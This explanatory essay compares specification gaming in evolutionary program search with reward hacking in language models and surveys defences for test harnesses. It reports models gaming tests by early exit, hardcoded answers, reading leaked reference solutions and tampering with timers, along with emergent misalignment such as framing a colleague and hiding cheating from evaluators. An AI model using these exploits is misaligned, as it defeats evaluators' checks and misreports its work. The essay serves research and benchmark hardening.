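The goal in the Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The harness checks that every point lies inside the outer triangle. Evolution beat sampling by 23% to 28% on this task at equal token budgets, its largest advantage with GPT-5 mini. Selection therefore found better valid answers here, and none of the 24,000 proposals won through an exploit.

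Mathematical constructions are easier to check than most software because the researchers want the output itself. A sorting program has to work on lists that nobody has tested, but a construction takes no inputs. For example, AlphaEvolve's record for the "kissing number" in 11 dimensions is an arrangement of 593 equal balls that all touch a central ball without overlapping. A checker can test every case by comparing all 175,528 pairs of balls.

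The checker still has to be sound in practice, since Vesper's impossible scores came from circle packing too.

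## Is this the same as reward hacking in trained models?

An evolved patch for PHP could pass a test by making the test script exit with code zero, which counted as success. Language models have learned much the same exploit through reinforcement learning, and the flaw in the tests is the same. But reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the model may try the exploit again on its next task, whereas program evolution leaves a bad program that someone can delete.

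### How the evolution stories reached machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research problems, included an evolved circuit among its examples of reward hacking. The circuit was supposed to keep time but instead worked as a radio, picking up emissions from a nearby computer. Because cases of reward hacking came from so many fields, the survey suggested that it may be a deep and general problem, and predicted that it would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

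*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cited the collection by Lehman and colleagues as evidence of "reward gaming", in which a reward function mistakenly gives a high reward to undesired behaviour. It distinguished this from "reward tampering", in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. GenProg's empty list fits the description of reward gaming, while the program that deleted the files of correct outputs fits that of reward tampering.

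A public list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, brought the evolution stories to a wider audience. She introduced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which mentions both evolutionary algorithms that game the fitness function and agents that hack their rewards. She meant the list for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

One copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. About 25 of them (40%) come from evolutionary search, though one or two are hard to classify. Fourteen of the 25 are credited to Lehman and colleagues. Only two entries are about program repair (GenProg's empty list and the deleted files). Most of the other evolved cases involve simulated creatures, robots, circuits or game players.

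The list contains only cases that people noticed and submitted, so the 40% shows how many of the literature's examples came from evolution, not how often evolution goes wrong. This copy of the list also predates today's coding agents, so evolution's share of the current list may be smaller.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind drew on the same list in *Specification gaming* (2020). They argue that finding a loophole can be a good sign when the aim is to test a learning algorithm, since it shows that the algorithm can achieve the objective it was given, but that it is a problem when the aim is to get the task done. They also expect better algorithms to need more careful objectives, because a strong optimiser may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

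Krakovna and colleagues write that an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect its own task specification, but an agent in the real world might. The deleted files show that a task specification can be as exposed in an ordinary test harness as in the real world.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applies the categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to evolution. For example, an evolved robot that earns points for each mess it cleans up might make new messes. Lehman treats this as the same problem that other kinds of machine learning have, but notes that a bad fitness function in a closed simulation usually wastes only time and computing power.

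### What remains after the search

A small example shows how training turns one exploit into a habit. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding problem. Three are honest but wrong and earn a reward of 0. The fourth calls `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program before any test can fail, and earns a reward of 1. A common training method subtracts the average reward, here 0.25, from each attempt's reward:

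honest attempts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

exploit: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

Training then makes the text of the fourth attempt more likely and that of the others less likely. If the model wrote "I can skip the tests by exiting early" before the code, that sentence also becomes more likely, and it could apply to thousands of other tasks.

In program evolution, the fourth program would enter the archive with the highest score. Its descendants might take over the search, but the exploit would disappear if someone deleted the archive. If a language model writes the mutations, the exploit can also spread through the programs shown in later prompts, but the model's weights stay the same.

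That separation would no longer hold if a developer later trained a model on the archive. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on demonstrations of reward hacking made models misbehave more broadly.

Reward hacking in trained models can also affect program evolution. The language models that write mutations have often been trained with reinforcement learning, so they may have learned to exploit tests before the search begins.

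### Blind edits and informed ones

GenProg used test runs to decide which statements to edit but chose each edit at random. A language model can read the tests and describe how they work. Bäuerle and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's exploits "particularly ingenious" because a language model writes its code changes.

The clearest early examples come from o3, an OpenAI model that METR tested. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program searched the Python functions that were running, found the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU. A comment in the code read, "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it".

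Generated kernels had also appeared faster than they were because of leftover answers and faulty timing, but their code did not always show whether the model had intended to exploit the test harness. The comment by o3 shows that it did intend this with its kernel.

A coding agent can also do more in a single attempt. It can read the test files, try an exploit, see an error message and try something else before it submits anything. An evolved program acts only when the harness runs it, and the search needs another round to respond to the result. However, some evolutionary systems, such as Vesper, now use agents to write their programs. In both kinds of search, the available exploits depend mainly on permissions. An evolved program can delete the reference outputs if it has permission, but even a capable model may not be able to without it.

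In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning directly with evolutionary search. They built simulations of 32 real regulations, such as a rule on insider trading, and left out the amendments that later closed known loopholes. A language model had to propose strategies that scored well under the old rules, but it was not told to look for loopholes.

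With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, independent sampling found 54%, and an evolutionary search, in which the language model combined and mutated earlier strategies, found 53%. Changing the weights helped, but the unchanged model found most of the same loopholes. The strategies were written plans and another language model simulated their results, so the gap may differ for exploits in code.

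### How often do trained models exploit their tests?

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

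METR tried four different instructions on one task, running each version 20 times, and none did much to stop o3 from cheating. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had used an exploit of this kind.

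Later benchmarks show how much the hacking rate depends on the task. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each hacked one, and Anthropic's Claude Code hacked three. Claude Code also gave 30 partial solutions, which Gabor and colleagues count separately. One of these solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all large ones.

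The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. For part of one problem, any positive whole number up to 10<sup>18</sup> was a valid answer, but the test accepted only 20250126. Codex wrote the expected answers into its program on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. What an agent should do here is debatable, since an honest solution will almost certainly fail.

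*ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates this conflict on purpose by changing the tests to contradict the task description, so any program that passes must violate the description. Stronger models generally passed more often.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four current models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie, so how honest a model looks depends heavily on the benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 text-based games, also found that a model's hacking rate in one setting does not predict its rate in another.

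Training also affects how often models game their tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested four pairs of open models in eight settings. Each pair had one model from before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and one from after it, and the later model gamed its task between 32% and 170% more often. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

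### A planted answer folder

Roth and colleagues also built a test that could detect hacking without relying on a judge. They took 89 computer tasks and added a folder named `admin` with the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. Each model did the tasks without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

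| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read `admin`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

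The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The figures in the first column are hard to interpret as cheating. The note in the folder only explains what the files are for, although Roth and colleagues write that it indicates agents should not explore the folder. An engineer who found such a folder in a project might well open it. The later columns are better evidence because the agents' instructions covered the folder more or less directly.

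Four of the five models usually obeyed once the warning mentioned a leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, and in one run it concluded that using the reference solution was "valid problem-solving, not circumvention". In another run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder but reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models search for an existing fix even when it is unavailable. The tasks were 20 difficult changes to large open-source projects. Gui had removed the real fix from each project's history and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the fix at least some of the time, especially on harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which made only one such search, and Gui considers that search ordinary engineering.

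Gui interprets the searches as a "learned shortcut" from training on tasks where the answer was available. This is plausible, since a search that never succeeds brings no reward in the test itself, but the experiment did not cover how the models were trained. Some of the searches Gui counts, such as listing the source code installed on the machine, could also have innocent purposes.

Government evaluators have seen similar behaviour. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, found examples of cheating when it used language models to search its past evaluation records. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

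Exploit rates were much lower on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reward hacking is widespread among trained models, but not any single estimate of how often it occurs.

### From hacking tests to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users or pretending to share their developers' goals. Researchers had given the models information about hacks, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that those hacks could pass. This effect, which has no counterpart in classical program evolution, is a case of "emergent misalignment",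 in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader misbehaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. In two separate training runs of the same small model, the rates of framing were 65% and 39%. Most of the other misbehaviour rates were far lower.

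Golechha and colleagues also found that the synthetic documents alone made two of the models behave worse, before any reinforcement learning. Hacking may therefore not be the only cause of the wider misbehaviour in experiments that use such documents.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told the model about two exploits, exiting early and storing the expected answers. The model learned to hack almost every time, and as it did, its score for misbehaviour in other situations rose. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

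The effect largely disappeared when the training prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to hack, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as rarely as models that had not learned to hack. This technique is called inoculation prompting. It had also worked in Anthropic's experiment, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

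Inoculation prompting shows why the weights matter. With or without the extra sentence in the prompt, the model learns to write programs that exit early or contain stored answers, and an archive would keep those programs in the same way. Yet the sentence changed how the model later behaved in a trading firm. Training must therefore have carried over more than the code, perhaps an association between hacking and being the kind of system that breaks rules.

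Jose and Stastny tried to remove this association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model then described hacking more favourably, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents.

Learning to hack does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. When researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of hackable coding tasks, without telling them about the exploits, both models learned to hack often but showed almost no new misbehaviour elsewhere. The studies rely on artificial scenarios and language-model judges. They show that learning to hack can change a model's behaviour outside coding, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

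A discarded program cannot change in this way. The GenProg program that returned an empty list had no behaviour beyond its own code, and deleting it left the mutation procedure unchanged.

### Do "cheating" and "deception" fit?

NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, not the model's. A solution counts as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the evaluation, even if the model broke no explicit rule and could not have known the solution was unwanted. This definition suits people who need to know whether a score is valid. GenProg's empty list was cheating under this definition, although nothing in GenProg represented what its users wanted.

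In everyday use, cheating also implies that the cheater knows they are doing something wrong. There is some evidence of this for trained models. After o3 produced the plan for its false kernel, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognise a violation when asked, but not that it had considered the question before acting.

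Records of a model's reasoning are better evidence on that point. OpenAI ran METR's automated classifier on the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3 and shared the 15 highest-scoring cases. METR reviewed them by hand and confirmed that o3 had reasoned about reward hacking.

Deception also requires an attempt to make someone believe something false. Claude Opus 5 opened the planted tests in one of the tasks by Roth and colleagues and used the answers, but it said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. By contrast, the UK institute's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, says that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". That is closer to deception, though a model can also give a false answer because it is mistaken about what it did.

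In classical evolution, "hacking" describes only how the result looks to a person. Ofria's organisms appeared to play dead because selection had removed the ones that kept replicating during the test.

### How far does the analogy go?

For exploits of the harness, there is a strong case for treating specification gaming in program evolution and reward hacking in trained models as one problem. As with the GPU kernels, an exploit seems to depend more on the harness than on the kind of search, and the same repair will stop it in both. The formal definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues also depends on how two scores rank the candidates, not on how a search produces them.

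A sceptic could argue that the evolution examples are ordinary software bugs. A programmer wrote a check that accepts an empty list and a search found the mistake, which is weak evidence of how an AI system will behave. METR partly agrees. It suggests that older systems exploited their objectives because they did not understand what the designers wanted. Its example is an agent that circled in a boat-racing game without any general knowledge of what a race is.

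Recent results give the sceptic some support. In *SpecBench*, deliberate exploits were rare. Programs more often did well on the public tests and badly on the held-out ones because their features worked separately but not together, a common fault in human-written software too. In one of the exploits, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead produced a program that recognised the public tests and returned stored outputs. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones.

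Krakovna and colleagues reply that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. A designer who assumes that a simulator obeys the laws of physics makes the same kind of mistake as one who assumes that a city's traffic system has no security holes. This answers the claim that bugs are irrelevant, since software also calculates the rewards for trained models. But the anecdotes are still not evidence of how often trained models exploit their rewards, or of what they know when they do.

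Others think the analogy makes the problem look too mild. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns of "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a model uses knowledge of its own training to choose exploits that its supervisors are unlikely to notice. METR similarly worries that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking may teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses. Classical evolution can also produce programs that escape a check, but it has to find each one by chance.

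However, a model that understands the test may also understand an instruction not to exploit it. A short warning not to exploit a possible leak cut Claude Opus 5's exploit rate from 30.7% to 2.3%. Developers can't control classical evolution systems such as GenProg this way, because those systems don't interpret instructions. Instructions don't always work on models, though, as the results for o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed.

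LLM-driven evolution combines a trained model, which writes the programs, with selection, in which a score determines which programs survive. A model that rarely hacks might be safer for writing mutations. But none of these benchmarks tested models in that role, and selection could still amplify the few exploits such a model wrote.

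## What stops a program from passing for the wrong reason?

A warning in the prompt can stop some language models from exploiting a test, but others exploit it anyway, and a warning has no effect on random mutation. Most other defences change the test harness, so they work regardless of what wrote the program. Of these, writing better tests usually takes the least effort.

### Better tests

Held-out inputs expose stored answers, and fresh random inputs can do the same during the search. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, went a step further while using AlphaEvolve on three mathematical problems. One was to reconstruct a graph, a set of points joined by lines, from copies that each lack one point. The numbering of the points is arbitrary, so a correct method must work for any numbering. Bérczi's harnesses typically renumber each test case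 at random several times and use the worst result, or something close to it:

score(case) = min(score<sub>1</sub>, score<sub>2</sub>, …, score<sub>*S*</sub>)

Suppose a program relies on the numbering and succeeds 80% of the time. Averaging its results would give it a score of about 0.8. If its score is instead the lowest of five results, it passes only if it succeeds all five times, which has a probability of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

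The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for kernels on Huawei's AI chips, with 20 public tests for each of 53 tasks. No two tests for a task have the same total input size or the same range of values. At least half have row lengths that do not fit the chip's preferred 512-byte blocks, and some inputs contain infinities or the largest numbers the format can store. Another 80 tests per task will stay on Huawei's server, where no one tuning a kernel can access them.

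A harness should also check the form of the output. An evolved list with a false length passes Python's usual type check but fails a stricter one:

```python
isinstance(answer, list)   # True: accepts modified kinds of list
type(answer) is list       # False: accepts only the built-in kind
```

CANN Bench applies the stricter check to tensors and so rejects objects that delay their computation until the timer has stopped. Similarly, counting the retained tokens would have exposed the KV-cache policies that discarded nothing.

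Larger test cases take longer to run, so it makes sense to save them for the leading programs. SIMCoV's missing boundary checks caused a crash only on a grid with 625 times as many points as the one used in the search, and running a test that size on every variant would have been very slow.

Even good tests become less useful when the search is given too much detail about them. Cheng and colleagues evolved a scheduler for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. The scheduler cut costs by 7.7% when the language model was given only the overall score, 13.0% when it was also given the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it was given a detailed breakdown of every case. They blame overfitting for the drop from 13.0% to 10.2%.

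Cheng and colleagues also recommend penalising long programs, to discourage stored answers. A length penalty would not have helped with GenProg, whose wrong patches mostly made programs shorter.

### Tests that evolve too

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) let the tests evolve along with the programs. The programs were sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the numbers at two positions if they are in the wrong order. The goal was to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the best network known at the time used 60.

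A rare failure can survive random testing. For example, one network that sorts three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, it still sorts seven of the eight possible inputs made of zeros and ones, failing only on 1, 1, 0, which it turns into 1, 0, 1. Ten random tests from those eight inputs would miss the failure about 26% of the time.

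A network that sorts every 16-digit sequence of zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers, so 65,536 tests are enough to check it completely. But Hillis had a population of 65,536 networks, and checking them all this way would have taken more than four billion tests per round.

Hillis therefore began with samples of tests. After a few rounds, most tests had become too easy to separate good networks from mediocre ones. A few imperfect designs took over the population and progress stopped. The best network used 65 comparisons.

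Hillis then added a second population of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 tests. A parasite earned a point each time the network at the same place on a grid failed one of its tests. If many networks shared a weakness, the tests that exposed it earned points and spread, which lowered those networks' scores. This method found a network with 61 comparisons. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best result for each method.

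Hillis evolved tests to make the search more effective, but they can also defend against exploits. A program that fails only on rare inputs is less likely to survive, and nobody has to guess which inputs those are. Evolving the tests also reduces the computation needed for testing, because each network needs only a few tests per round.

Evolving tests still depend on a sound oracle. If the oracle checked only the order of the output, GenProg's empty list would pass any test that evolved. Tests can also become so hard that every program fails, which leaves selection no basis for favoring one program over another. And a test that programs no longer fail may die out before an old weakness returns, so the final network should still be run on all 65,536 tests.

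In 2008, Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao applied the idea to bug repair by evolving programs against unit tests. The user had to supply a formal specification, which determined the right answer for each new test. In preliminary experiments, their method fixed bugs in a sorting program. GenProg needed no specification, but it had no way to work out the right answers for new tests.

### Separating the program from the harness

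Better inputs do not help when a program can change the verdict. To prevent this, the harness has to run the program where it cannot reach the reference outputs, the timer or the test code. A well-isolated test might go like this:

1. The harness creates a random input and starts the candidate in a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a function replaced in one stays intact in the other.
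2. The candidate can read the input and write one output file, but has no other permissions.
3. The harness stops its own clock when the full output arrives, then ends the candidate's process.
4. Only then does the harness calculate the reference output and compare the two.

This arrangement would have stopped the program that deleted the correct outputs, the kernels that returned leftover answers and the ones that replaced the timer. It would also have stopped the PHP patches that made a test script exit early, if the verdict depended on the output rather than the exit code. It would not have stopped the empty list, which is an ordinary output.

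Isolation makes short programs harder to time, because starting a process can take milliseconds while some GPU kernels finish in microseconds. Many harnesses therefore keep the timer close to the candidate and guard it. CANN Bench runs each task in a new process and rejects a run if something has tampered with the timing functions. It gives credit for speed only when it can attribute the measured work to the submitted kernel.

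Gao and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in their defences. Their tools cannot reliably detect work on several streams, so the team restricts kernels that use several streams, including legitimate ones. People have to review precompiled machine code. An optional second run on new inputs would catch stored outputs, but it is off by default. Gao and colleagues report no attacks on their harness, so it is unclear how well these defences work in practice.

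A harness also must restrict which code the search can change. OpenEvolve's markers failed because nothing enforced them. A harness could enforce them by keeping its own copy of the program and taking only the permitted function from each candidate, so edits elsewhere never run. Bérczi treats the harness as "immutable mathematics" and usually lets AlphaEvolve rewrite a single function. Even so, Bérczi had to close loopholes in the scoring, and found several short runs more useful for this than one long run.

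Tight limits can also exclude good solutions, such as the border of zeros that made SIMCoV's faster code safe. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and allowing whole-file rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before allowing those rewrites, they would remove from the file any code the search does not need.

### Proving that two programs agree

Tests check some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken combined tests and proofs in STOKE (*Stochastic Superoptimization*, 2012), a system that searches for the fastest sequence of machine instructions with the same effect as a given piece of code. Like program evolution, STOKE makes random edits and depends on a score, but it changes one candidate at a time instead of breeding a population.

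STOKE normally runs each candidate on 32 tests and adds up its errors. In simplified form, the cost is

cost = wrong bits + illegal memory accesses + arithmetic faults + 2 × undefined reads

If the right answer is 13 (1101 in binary) and the candidate returns 9 (1001), one bit is wrong and the penalty is 1. If the candidate also reads a register that nothing has filled, the penalty rises to 3.

STOKE restricts memory access much more than the hardware does. It records which addresses the original program uses in each test and counts an access to any other address as an error. SIMCoV's reads outside its array would have counted as errors under this rule, even when the GPU allowed them. Memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer can miss a read that lands in another valid array, but STOKE's rule would catch it unless the original program used the same address in that test.

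During the search, STOKE also estimates each candidate's speed by adding up the typical delay of its instructions, so there is no timer to exploit. It measures actual running times only for the best candidates at the end.

When a candidate passes every test, STOKE translates it and the original program into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to look for a starting state that would make their results differ. If none exists, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns one, which becomes a new test. For the absolute-value function with a special case for −4, it might return the input −1.

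STOKE needs both tests and proofs because proofs are slow. It could run almost 500,000 tests per second but fewer than 100 proofs. In practice, a few failed proofs were enough to produce tests that reliably predicted whether a candidate was correct.

The method worked well on short code. For a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, STOKE found a version 1.6 times as fast as the code the compiler gcc produced at full optimisation. This version was also slightly faster than code written by an expert, and STOKE proved it equivalent to the original.

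STOKE could not handle loops, and its candidates had at most 50 instructions. A fixed formula can describe 20 instructions in a row, but the number of times a loop runs can vary, so proving something about every possible run usually requires an invariant, a statement that remains true each time round the loop. STOKE instead improved the code between loops, and on one program with a loop its result was slower than gcc's.

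The solver might never finish if it had to reason about two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, so STOKE assumed only that each operation gives the same result for the same inputs. This simplification can prevent STOKE from proving that two equivalent programs agree, but it does not make different programs look equivalent.

Requiring a proof of correctness stops a wrong program from being accepted, but the score can still lead the search towards one. One of STOKE's tasks was to round a number up to the next power of two. For 5, the answer is 8, or 1000 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong and scores well. On this task and two others where a similar wrong program scored well, STOKE failed to find a correct program from a random start, though it could still improve the original code.

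Language models now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, where a small program checks every step. This could relax the limit on length, because a model can propose the invariant and the rest of the proof, and checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one. The model doesn't have to be reliable, since a wrong proof fails the check. A search could require such a proof for every program it returns. But for software that uses files, networks or GPUs, someone would first have to describe formally how those behave.

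A proof also guarantees only what the specification requires. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list has a short, valid proof. STOKE uses the original program as its specification, so its faster versions reproduce the original's bugs. The harness must keep the specification fixed, because a candidate that could weaken it or add assumptions could make almost anything provable.

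### Models that attack and repair the harness

Few existing harnesses have a formal specification, and checking them for weaknesses by hand takes a long time. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated much of this checking. They first told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 computer tasks, without showing them the test code. The models found exploits in 323 tasks (16%). This measures how many tasks were vulnerable to a deliberate attack, not how often models cheat unprompted.

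The researchers then built a loop with three roles:

1. A "hacker" tries to pass the tests without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and if all fail, the loop ends.
2. A "fixer" reads the successful attack and changes the harness to block it.
3. A "solver" does the task honestly. If its solution fails, the loop discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, served as both the hacker and the fixer. For most of the loop, the hacker could read the test code, which let it find exploits that were hard to guess without seeing that code. On one GPU task, it slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and got a reported speedup of more than 93,000x. A stronger model that could not see the test code failed to find this exploit in 49 attempts. Fixers working on different tasks also shared their repairs.

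For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploits from public reports and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. The original harness accepted 62% of the 133 resulting kernels, and the final harness accepted none. The final harness also blocked every attack that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 devised without hints. When the hacker could not see the test code and fixers did not share repairs, 52% of the known exploits still worked. Either showing the hacker the test code or having fixers share repairs was enough to reduce this to 6% or less.

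These results are less conclusive for program evolution. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it earned a speedup of at least 12x, but a false speedup of 2x could be enough to win a search. The attackers also got no feedback from the harness, whereas program evolution scores every candidate and may test thousands of them, so it has many more chances to find a remaining weakness.

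The loop was less effective on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints. Some tasks cannot be tested reliably in their current form. For example, one requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

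### When a harness rejects honest work

A harness that rejects everything blocks every exploit, and on KernelBench the loop nearly produced such a harness. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with the benchmark's fixed reference solution. Along with the exploits, the fixer blocked PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom GPU code, which the task instructions show as the normal way to submit a kernel. The reference solution never uses that function, so it still passed.

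| KernelBench harness | Known exploits accepted | Honest kernels accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest kernels accepted, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% | 90% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After an extra repair | 0% | 98% | 92% |

One fixer had noticed and corrected the problem during the loop, but the correction was lost when the task imported shared repairs that still contained the fault. After the loop, the researchers showed a fixer an honest kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The harness then accepted honest kernels again and still rejected every known exploit. The success on KernelBench therefore depends on a repair made outside the loop.

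Even with a language model as the solver on Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared part of a calculation with a reference. The test blocked programs that falsely reported success, but it also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula. A single honest solution shows that a task is still possible, but the harness may still reject other good approaches. In program evolution, such a harness could eliminate the original ideas that the search is meant to find.

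The hardening runs and tests cost about $5,000 in total for model use, and the main KernelBench experiments also needed an eight-GPU server for about two days. That may be affordable for a widely used benchmark, or for a harness about to score thousands of programs, but it is a lot for one small experiment.

### Scoring closer to real use

Another approach is to measure what users want. *RealisticTritonBench* does this with 31 tasks taken from accepted changes to PyTorch and two systems for running language models. Its harness puts each generated kernel into the original software and runs an AI model that uses it. The kernel succeeds only if it passes its own tests, does not make the model less accurate, and keeps the model's response time within about 2% of the time with the developers' own version.

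Five language models passed all the kernel tests in 43% of attempts but succeeded overall in only 19%. More than half of the kernels that passed their tests therefore made the full system slower or less accurate. The study does not suggest that these kernels were exploits, and many probably had ordinary faults, but a search guided only by the kernel tests would have scored them as fully correct.

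Tests like these take a lot of labor to build and a lot of computation to run. The researchers examined about 2,000 code changes by hand to find the 31 tasks, and each test requires running a large AI system. It would often be more practical to test only a search's best programs this way than to test every candidate. The researchers argue that whole-system tests are harder to exploit, but they did not ask a model to try to exploit them.

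CANN Bench ties its scores to the hardware. For each test, Gao and colleagues calculate the shortest time that the chip could possibly need, *T*<sub>limit</sub>, and measure the time of existing software, *T*<sub>base</sub>. A kernel that takes time *T* scores

(*T*<sub>base</sub> − *T*<sub>limit</sub>) / (*T* − *T*<sub>limit</sub> + *T*<sub>base</sub> − *T*<sub>limit</sub>)

If existing software takes 5 milliseconds and the limit is 4, matching the software scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. As in NVIDIA's benchmark, a time below the limit leads to a review, but Gao and colleagues do not cap the score. In this example, a false time of 3.1 milliseconds would score 10, and a time of 3 would make the harness divide by zero. A search should not receive scores for times below the limit until someone has reviewed them.

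### How much must someone foresee?

Banning a trick works only if someone has thought of it. Random test inputs require less foresight, because nobody has to guess that a program will treat −4 as a special case. Isolation requires a complete list of what the program can reach, including indirect routes like the one through PHP's test script. A proof covers every input, but whoever writes the specification has to think of every property that matters. Whole-system tests need realistic workloads, and can miss a fault that appears only under other workloads.

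Listing what a program may do is generally safer than listing what it may not. STOKE does this with memory addresses, and AlphaEvolve's users did it when they allowed only step functions. Such a list can block unforeseen exploits, but it also blocks unforeseen legitimate methods. For example, STOKE penalises a correct program for reading a harmless address that the original program did not use.

The hacker-fixer loop uses a model to look for some of the weaknesses that people would otherwise have to foresee, but it can repair only those that its hacker finds. On Terminal Bench, people had devised all eight known exploits. The most successful worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and in 73% afterwards.

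Checking the code or the scores may still expose an exploit that gets past all these defences. Vesper and robust-kbench use language models to read candidate programs, which can catch a suspicious method even when its output looks normal. Implausibly good scores can also reveal an exploit, as they did with the KV-cache policies.
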